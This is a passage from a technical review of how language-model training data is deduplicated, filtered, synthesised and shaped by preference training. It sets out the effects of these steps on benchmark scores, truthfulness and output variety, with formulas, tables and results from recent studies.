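Most pipelines start with Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Programs extract the readable text from each page's HTML, then filter it with simple rules and remove duplicates. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) documents these steps for a family of French and English models from Inria, a French research institute. Rules cut the French web text from 5.8 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion, and deduplication then cut it to 822 billion. For English, the team used a collection from which other researchers had already removed 80% of the text as near-copies.

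Their deduplication program uses a method called MinHash. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of 13 words, runs every sequence through a function that turns it into an arbitrary number, and keeps the smallest number. If two documents have a fraction s of all their sequences in common, their smallest numbers match with probability s. The program repeats this with 128 functions in 16 groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers match in any group:

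probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

Two pages that share half their sequences have about a 6% chance of a match, while two that share 80% have about a 95% chance.

Changing one word in the middle of a page alters only 13 sequences, so the program still finds lightly edited copies, but it misses retellings. It will reduce a myth that one website pasted onto a thousand pages to roughly one copy, but keep all the versions that a thousand people wrote in their own words. Deduplication may also leave more facts with a single mention, which would raise Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination. Godey and colleagues partly reversed deduplication for their English text by sampling a document more often if it originally had many copies.

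Mohri and colleagues measured how much of their Common Crawl sample remained after each filter:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Text that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| No excessive repetition of lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| At least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| All of these and similar rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| RefinedWeb, then deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

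None of the rules tests whether a statement is true. The false statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, is in English, doesn't repeat itself and contains both "the" and "of".

### What a quality classifier measures

A quality classifier is a small program that scores each document so that the developer can keep the highest-scoring ones. Developers usually train it in one of two ways. DCLM's classifier learned to distinguish a chosen set of good text from ordinary web pages. The good text was model-written instructions with answers and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, a large language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings. The two classifiers therefore measure different kinds of quality: resemblance to forum explanations for DCLM and to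 teaching material for FineWeb-Edu.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what the DCLM kind of classifier prefers. An ideal one gives document x the score

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the good set and on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose general explanations make up 5% of the good set and 4% of the web, while worked exam questions make up 1% of the good set and 0.02% of the web. The explanations score 0.56 and the exam questions 0.98, even though explanations are five times as common in the good set. The classifier favours whatever is unusual for the web.

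Godey and colleagues came closer to selecting for truth. They had Llama 3.1, a large open model, label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, using six criteria that included factual reliability and the use of credible sources. They trained a smaller classifier to predict these labels, and it reached an F1 score of about 75%. The classifier gave a high label to about 5% of the documents that Llama had labelled low, and it used only the first 512 tokens of each document. More importantly, nobody checked the documents against other sources. The labels reflect Llama's judgments of plausibility, so a myth that Llama had learned could pass the filter.

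Rating every page with a large model would cost too much. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by grouping pages with similar meanings and having a model rate a sample from each group. If nearly all the sampled pages are good or nearly all are bad, the program keeps or discards the whole group. Otherwise, it splits the group and repeats the process. This improved scores on eight benchmarks compared with random selection. But the method would discard a page containing an original argument if the page resembled thousands of worthless ones.

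### Better scores on exam questions

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model's text came from FineWeb, a lightly filtered collection, and another's from a subset of the more heavily filtered DCLM. The DCLM model averaged 52.5% on ten benchmarks and the FineWeb model 45.1%. The difference was far from even across the tests:

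| Test | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 37.2% | 55.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 32.8% | 45.0% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 46.4% | 46.1% |

The two collections differ in more than their quality filters, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the classifier. Still, the DCLM model was much better at answering exam-style questions and no better at choosing how an ordinary passage continues. We would expect this if the filter selects text that looks like questions and answers.

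Filtering may also select benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues hid 35 of them, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and had four classifiers rank them all. The DCLM classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a mathematics test, in the top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked them high, but Godey and colleagues' own classifier did not favour them much. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and a leaked test question is among them, the question's share of the training text can rise 20-fold.

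Leaked questions are common in at least one real corpus. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training text of OLMo 2, which included DCLM, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some matches aren't evidence of a leak, since "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places. It is also unclear how much the leaks helped. OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others, but nine other models also did better on them, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, so the matched questions may be easier.

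To find out how much leaks could raise a score, the researchers added test questions to the last training stage of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model matched the average score of Qwen2 7B, a stronger model, only when the questions made up about 16% of the text in that stage. The researchers consider that much leakage unlikely in a real corpus. A quality filter can therefore inflate a benchmark score, but accidental leaks probably don't explain most of the gain.

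### Removing bad text or finding good text

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a classifier helps because it finds text like the good set, as many developers assume. They trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller fractions of a web corpus, always leaving enough text to avoid repetition. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. But for most good sets they tried, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the good set itself, and sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

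To explain this, they split one good set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. Some of the good set looks like ordinary web text, and the classifier in effect filters that out too, leaving text that is closer to the benchmarks.

The researchers also claim that filtered web text can be better than the good set, even when the good set is large enough to train on. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment compared a loose filter with a strict one, and neither model was trained on text that people had carefully collected. For the good set, the researchers took the top 20% of the web corpus according to one classifier. They then trained a second classifier on that set and used it to select the top 1% of the corpus. The model trained on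 the top 20% scored 50.1% on the benchmark, and the model trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%.

If clean text is easier to learn from, a model trained on it might predict even messy text better than a model trained on messy text would. Nait Saada and colleagues found this effect when they made text messy by scrambling the words in some documents. Training on a less scrambled mixture usually gave better predictions of a more scrambled one, except when the training text was entirely unscrambled. They found no such pattern when they compared text by its classifier score. They conclude that the classifier measures something closer to style or subject, and that it helps mainly by making the training text more like the tests.

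### When unfiltered text wins

Filtering also leaves less text to train on, and a developer with enough computing power will eventually run out. Mohri and colleagues studied this by training models on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and the unfiltered samples had 670 million to 10 billion tokens. The researchers repeated the text many times during training. Their main measure was the average loss on three cleaner datasets, including FineWeb-Edu.

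On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of catching up with four of the five. Larger samples needed more training. The table shows when a model with a billion parameters, trained on everything, overtook the best result that a model of the same size achieved on the RefinedWeb version:

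| Unfiltered sample | Readings of the sample needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | About 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | About 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | About 100 billion |

With 80 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered 10-billion-token sample never overtook the filtered one.

These results don't show that a bad page is as useful as a good one, because the filtered text ran out. DCLM-Baseline's filters left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so a model trained on them was soon training on repeated text. Mohri and colleagues also ran the comparison with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. A developer faces the same choice between repeating clean text and adding worse text only after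 using up the clean text on the web. The result is therefore compatible with Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, in which the filtered text never ran out.

For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that leaving the text unfiltered will beat RefinedWeb's filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation of the largest training runs, which they put at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. One of their two calculations assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ operations implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole pool about 40 times. The prediction also extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large.

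The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one standard type of model and included no post-training. They add that small samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole web, and that the pages in theirs date from before 2023, when models had written little of the web's text. They still expect filtering to matter when computing power is scarce, as it is now for the full web and will be for some years.

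### Junk is easier to ignore than a falsehood

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk text, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Large models still performed well with either kind. A model with 330 million parameters even did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled page about France still mentions Paris, so a model can learn something from it.

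A model can do this because it can distinguish junk from normal text. The researchers give a simplified mathematical model in which a large enough network learns each kind of text separately, while a smaller one cannot learn them all. Their proof assumes that the input shows which kind of text is coming, and the advantage disappears when it doesn't. For example, the first token of a document doesn't show whether the words are in order, and the model trained with shuffled pages lost its lead there.

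A well-written falsehood is much harder to tell apart from the truth, because it looks like a fact, and Mohri and colleagues expect that enough copies of one would teach a model the wrong answer. In a second simplified model, a network gives each answer the share it has among similar training documents. If P is the correct answer's share before filtering, the filter lowers the loss on the correct answer by

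−ln(P + (1 − P) × share of wrong documents kept / share of right documents kept)

Seven of the ten documents about Australia's capital are correct, so P is 0.7. A filter that keeps only the six reference works raises the correct share to 100%. A filter that keeps half of the correct documents and half of the wrong ones leaves the share at 70%. A filter that selects for confident prose might keep all three wrong documents and only four of the correct ones, which would lower the share to 57%. So a filter improves accuracy on a subject only if its measure of quality correlates with truth on that subject.

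The researchers briefly checked how much false text Common Crawl contains. They searched it for documents relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0. These results are reassuring about those subjects, but the researchers chose the subjects partly because their questions contain rare keywords that are easy to search for. Also, few people have firm mistaken beliefs about medical genetics. The researchers did not search for the 10% brain myth or the effects of knuckle cracking, and they accept that models trained on everything may learn some inaccuracies.

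Deleting false or offensive text has drawbacks. A page that corrects a myth usually has to state it first, so a filter that looks for the myth could delete the correction too. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which Mohri and colleagues also cite, argues that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations and so makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Pretraining on mistakes may help in a similar way, since Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic model seemed to compute both the true and the false answer. But a mistake such as a false date can't be recognised from the wording, as toxicity often can.

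### Labelling text instead of deleting it

A developer could also keep the poor text and label it as poor. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compared this approach with filtering. Every training text began with a quality label, but some models trained on all quality levels and others only on the higher ones. Including the lower levels consistently improved performance, and the gap widened with more computation. Beyond about 10²¹ operations, training on only the top level made the model worse. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that large training runs need more text than a strict filter leaves.

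Labels could also help with mistakes, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model made less use of definitions tagged as unreliable. But *Introspective X Training* labeled text by quality, so it doesn't show whether naming each page's publisher would teach a model to discount that publisher's errors. It also cites evidence that deleting text works well for suppressing an ability altogether.

### Selecting for variety

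A filter that scores pages one at a time can keep thousands of good pages that all teach a model the same thing. Lee and colleagues designed Spokes to choose a varied set instead. It calculates each document's gradient, which shows how the document would change a small model's parameters, and measures the similarity of every pair of gradients. The set's diversity is an effective number, calculated with the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors about time, except that the eigenvalues of the similarity table, scaled to add up to 1, replace the metaphors' shares. Two pairs of identical documents, with no similarity between the pairs, would score 2. A random set of 500,000 DCLM documents scored 315, and the set that Spokes chose scored about 800. Removing documents with similar meanings, a more common method, added only 7 points.

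Lee and colleagues then used each method to select half of each collection and trained models on the selected text. Their quality scores came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

| Selection method | Average benchmark score, DCLM | Average benchmark score, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| Quality only | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Diversity only | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0% | 46.5% |

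The combination did best in both collections, but most of the differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs. The quality filter's poor result on FineWeb comes entirely from one yes-or-no test, where accuracy fell from 64.1% to 49.5%. On the other nine tests, the quality filter beat random selection by about one point on average. Without the yes-or-no test, the combination's lead over the quality filter on FineWeb shrinks from 1.9 points to about 0.6.

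Other researchers have also found benefits from varied data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that DCLM's classifier probably gives too much weight to good prose and too little to computer code, and that adding a varied selection of code produced the best overall model. *SPARQ* (2025) found that when the data was model-written problems, selecting for quality helped with familiar kinds of problem, while selecting for variety helped with unfamiliar ones.

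### Truth and originality after filtering

All of these studies evaluate pretraining filters by benchmark scores or loss. None trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered text and then compared how often the two versions repeated common myths or how new their ideas were. Researchers have rarely measured novelty after filtering. Gopher's improvement on TruthfulQA may have come from its heavily filtered text, but there was no version trained on unfiltered text to compare it with.

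The most direct measurement of how filtering affects truthfulness comes from fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of removing doubtful claims from training examples. One checked each claim against outside documents, and the other used the model's own internal estimate of whether the claim was true. The second method left more claims that the documents didn't support, but the model trained on those examples wrote more factual text, as measured against the same documents. One possible reason is that training a model on true claims it hasn't already learned also trains it to state things it hasn't learned.

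Godey and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about originality. They had Llama 3.3 rate how well their models and others continued stories, news reports and scientific abstracts. Their 8-billion-parameter model did especially well in French, including on originality, although it scored 10 points below OLMo 2 on English benchmarks. They attribute the high ratings to their filter, which favors good writing over educational content. But the models also differed in size, design and the amount of French in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. When the researchers continued training on mixtures with more and more test questions, the ratings for originality, style and coherence each fell by about half a point out of five, while grammar hardly changed. Training on text that raises benchmark scores may therefore make a model's writing duller.

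More varied training text seems to make a model's output more varied, at least in later training. *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples from up to 13 genres and counted how many of a model's answers to the same prompt were really different from each other. The count rose steadily with the number of genres. *No Model Required* (2026) found that the choice of filter also matters when models train repeatedly on model-written text. Selecting documents with less predictable wording produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences in the output than using no filter, while a filter aimed directly at repetition produced no improvement.

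Uzunoglu and colleagues' results on one-off facts suggest that pretraining filters also affect the novelty of a model's outputs. A filter that keeps 2% of the web must discard many such facts, which could make a model more reliable but less inventive. A benchmark of exam questions would detect only the change in reliability.

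## Synthetic text, preference training and the range of outputs

A developer who keeps only 2% of the web may run short of text, and one remedy is to have a model write more, called synthetic data. After pretraining, developers also train models to give the answers that people prefer. Both practices can make outputs more reliable but can also narrow their range.

### The case for model-written text

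Few web pages explain a subject in order, with worked examples and exercises, but a language model can write pages that do. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of Microsoft's phi models, a small code-writing model trained partly on textbook passages and exercises written by a larger model.

Developers now often have a model reword existing web pages instead of inventing new ones. This tidies the prose but keeps the subjects and facts that people chose to write about. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes Nvidia's synthetic data software, cites an early paper on this method (*Rephrasing the Web*) and a later guide to generating trillions of tokens.

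Rewording a page probably keeps many of its mistakes too. Suppose a model turns a careless forum post that names Sydney as Australia's capital into encyclopaedia prose. The new version lacks the careless style that would have helped the next model learn that the writer was unreliable. If the first model produces ten versions of the post, one person's mistake appears in ten documents, and training removes scattered errors much more easily than the same error repeated.

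### Training on nothing but earlier output

A larger worry is what happens when models learn from the output of earlier models, generation after generation. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows the problem in its simplest form. A program draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting, sets the new variance to the average squared distance between the numbers and their own mean. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so for n numbers

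expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

Most runs end up narrower than the average, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. The median variance is about 13% of the original. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36% after 100 generations. Bias therefore speeds up the narrowing but isn't its only cause, which agrees with the theoretical results in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

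Text loses rare facts in a similar way. Suppose one statement in a million reports a particular fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million statements. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, also about 37%. If the next model trains only on those statements, it can't learn the fact. Writing more text makes this fact less likely to be lost, but rarer facts can still disappear, and any real corpus contains many facts that appear only once.

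Researchers call this process model collapse, and Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known study of it in 2024. According to the summary of the finding in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each generation loses more of the rare events and unusual wording, until the model's output becomes repetitive.

Sampling settings can matter far more than chance. The 1% figure assumes that the program samples from each curve without changing it. At a temperature of 0.5, the program would square the curve's height at every point before sampling, which would halve the variance in every generation.

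### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each generation's text replaces the text before it, whereas new text on the web mostly adds to what is already there. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models no longer collapse if developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose the program keeps every number it has drawn and adds 100 more in each generation. By generation t, the new numbers are only 1/t of a pool that is t times as large, and the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(100t²). That is 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. These losses add up to less than 2%, however long the process continues:

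| Generations | Expected variance if new numbers replace the old | Expected variance if new numbers join the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

By the hundredth generation, only 1% of the pool is real data. The variance persists because the early synthetic numbers also resemble the real ones.

Later work mostly accepts this result but disputes how reassuring it is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, which is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained only on real data. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which as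 little as 1% synthetic data changed how very large models scale. It argues that languages with little written text face the greatest risk, because the amount of generated text can easily exceed the amount of real text.

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers use the term in several senses. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), for example, "total collapse" means that a model has lost all information about the original distribution. A model could be far from total collapse and still have lost many unusual facts and turns of phrase.

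A more serious objection is that developers usually keep only the best of what a model writes, and the rule they use to select it can be biased. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) tested this with simple distributions, using a checker that compared new samples with a limited reference set. For a distribution with many extreme values, the spread stayed close to its starting value of 2.0 when data accumulated without selection. With selection, it fell to about 0.24, and larger samples didn't help. In another test, the checker reduced the share of the rarest group of samples even though the original data were still in the pool.

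Keeping human text therefore protects against chance losses, but not against a filter that repeatedly selects typical text. These experiments used artificial distributions, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a commercial model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found signs of a similar effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data strengthened mathematical skills the model already had and weakened the ones it had barely learned, a change that an average score could hide.

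### How preference training narrows the choice

Preference training can narrow a model's output in a single round. Researchers call this mode collapse, which is easily confused with model collapse.

The developer first turns raters' choices into a reward, r, for each answer. In the usual model of these choices, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). The developer then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

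average reward − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p_ref(y))

Here p_ref is the reference model, the version from before preference training. The sum measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving.

At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) must be equal for all answers, and rearranging gives

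p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If two answers have the same reward, training does not change the ratio of their probabilities. But a slight preference can change it a lot. Suppose the reference model gives two metaphors equal probability and raters choose the first 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the trained model uses the first metaphor 88% of the time.

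Raters may also prefer familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = true quality + α log p_ref(y)

Putting this into the solution raises the reference probability to a power:

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

If α equals β, the power is 2. Two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then become 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52, or about 0.69 and 0.31. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does the same to a choice between two tokens, but training changes the probabilities of whole answers and makes the change part of the model. If raters can't tell a common myth from a less familiar truth, both count as equally good, and training makes the myth more likely in the same way.

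### Evidence that raters favour familiar text

To test for this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher average log-probability per token. Each increase of one standard deviation in the log-probability difference between the two answers raised the odds that the one with the higher log-probability was rated more helpful, by 42% with one base model and 47% with another.

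This is good evidence that raters like predictable text, but correctness is only one part of quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be more predictable than a muddled one, and raters would be right to prefer the clear one.

The size of the effect on training is also uncertain. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 to 0.65 using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, and a 60/40 split would become 61/39. A smaller β or bigger differences in probability between whole answers would strengthen the effect. The bias could therefore be real without explaining most of the narrowing.

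In a second test, five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. In one of the four datasets, GPT-4 rather than people had chosen the preferred answers.

### Comparing a model before and after

The Tulu 3 models allow a direct comparison between stages of post-training because their developers released a copy from each stage. *Verbalized Sampling* measures variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers, written as a percentage. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 22.5% for the base version to 5.3% after instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training.

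Other comparisons point in the same direction. West and Potts's 2025 paper is titled *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues (2024) for a loss of variety after preference training. The 30.1% fall in the Creativity Index that Lu and colleagues reported is also consistent with this.

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces the variety of outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Fortier and colleagues, by contrast, found that answers to open-ended requests were already very similar after instruction tuning. The cited study also found that after post-training, the answers to each of 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. That isn't necessarily a loss,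 since a model that always answers a factual question correctly should give the same answer each time, but the same figure would be much more worrying for requests for a poem.

Instruction tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either less varied or more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data. Fine-tuning on example answers could bring both kinds of model closer to the variety of that text.

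The choice of examples can also give a model specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern with the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. So at least some of the sameness in model-written fiction comes from a small, identifiable set of documents that a developer could replace.

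### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called Verbalized Sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The idea is that a narrowed model still gives its most typical reply, but for this request that reply is a varied list.

The researchers' proof that such a list can match the base model's distribution assumes that the model can state the right probabilities, so whether it works is a matter for experiment. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows average variety, measured as before, and quality as judged by another model:

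| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: variety | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Poems: quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories: variety | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Stories: quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes: variety | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Jokes: quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Asking for an ordinary list, without probabilities, produced most of the gain for jokes and well over half of it for poems and stories. Human raters also found the answers more varied when the prompt asked for probabilities, although for jokes they scored only slightly higher than an ordinary list (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale).

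The probabilities mattered more when the aim was to match human writing. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared its answers with frequencies estimated from about 900 million web documents. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.54 for single answers, 0.44 for a list and 0.14 for a list with probabilities. A plain list gives every state equal weight, but people mention some states much more than others. The model had apparently retained some information about those frequencies, even though its single answers didn't reflect it.

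More varied output can also make better training data. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics problems and a second model wrote the solutions. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 40.7% on three mathematics tests before training on this data. Training on problems that GPT-4.1 wrote one at a time lowered the score to 34.5%, while training on problems from a prompt that asked for several at once, with probabilities, raised it to 45.5%.

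Later studies cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities adds much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for all of them and allowed 100 answers. When the prompt also asked for probabilities, its coverage fell to 87.2%, while a small Llama model's rose from 92.4% to 93.8%. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that a plain list often worked better. They suggest this is because they tuned list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, many more than earlier studies had.

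In Geng and colleagues' own method, a random number generator makes the random choices instead of the model. To write a story about a dog, for example, the model first lists possible settings, and the generator picks one. The model then lists roles for a dog in that setting, and so on until the plan is complete. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per request, this produced 7.1 times as much variety as asking directly, counting only answers with at least 95% of the average quality of direct answers. The method worked even when the model always chose its most likely token, and it worked better with more capable models, whose direct answers tended to be less varied.

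These results suggest that after post-training a model can still produce many of the same outputs, and that mainly their frequency changes. But random selection from a list doesn't reproduce the range of human writing, because it gives rare ideas the same chance as common ones and leaves out any idea the model never lists.

### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also change the training itself. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes several methods. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when choosing examples for preference training. Another method gives unique answers more weight, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

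The formula for preference training shows why this could work. A reward for rarity is like a negative α. If α is −β/2, the power is 0.5, and two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.55 and 0.45. But if α is below −β, the power becomes negative and the rarest answers become the most likely. Nonsense is also rare, so the method depends on a reward that also measures quality.

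*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some of a post-trained model's layers with those from the base model. This increased the variety of answers to open-ended questions in three model families while keeping most of the answers correct. Asking the model for several answers with their probabilities increased the variety further, so developers can combine the two methods.

### More factual answers with less in them

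*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* gives a measure of what greater reliability can cost. The researchers fine-tuned small models to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, using either Wikipedia text or text that the models had written themselves. They then checked each claim in the outputs against Wikipedia. These are the results for biographies by Mistral 7B:

| Fine-tuning data | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
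|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, only claims that Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, only claims that its internal activations marked as true | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The last method gave the most factual biographies, although Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in its training data. But keeping claims at random achieved about half of the improvement, because it also taught the model to write less and refuse more often. The original model made roughly 19 supported claims per biography, along with many unsupported ones. The most factual version made about eight supported claims and refused to answer more than a quarter of the time. Part of this loss occurred because the researchers kept the training examples short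 to compare the filters fairly.

Fine-tuning on correct human text can make a model less accurate. On short trivia questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 44.2% after fine-tuning on correct reference answers. It rose to 72.9% after fine-tuning on the model's own answers, filtered against the references, though the model then refused 19% of the questions. But a model's own text contains mostly information the model already has, so training on it is a poor way to add new knowledge.

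The training data that produced the most factual biographies was also the least varied. On a measure of distinct four-word sequences in the training biographies, the Wikipedia text scored 2.27, the model's text filtered against Wikipedia scored 2.12, and the text filtered by the model's own activations scored 2.04. The researchers consider these differences too small to explain the gains in accuracy. They measured variety only in the training data, so the experiment does not show whether the more factual models also wrote more uniform biographies.
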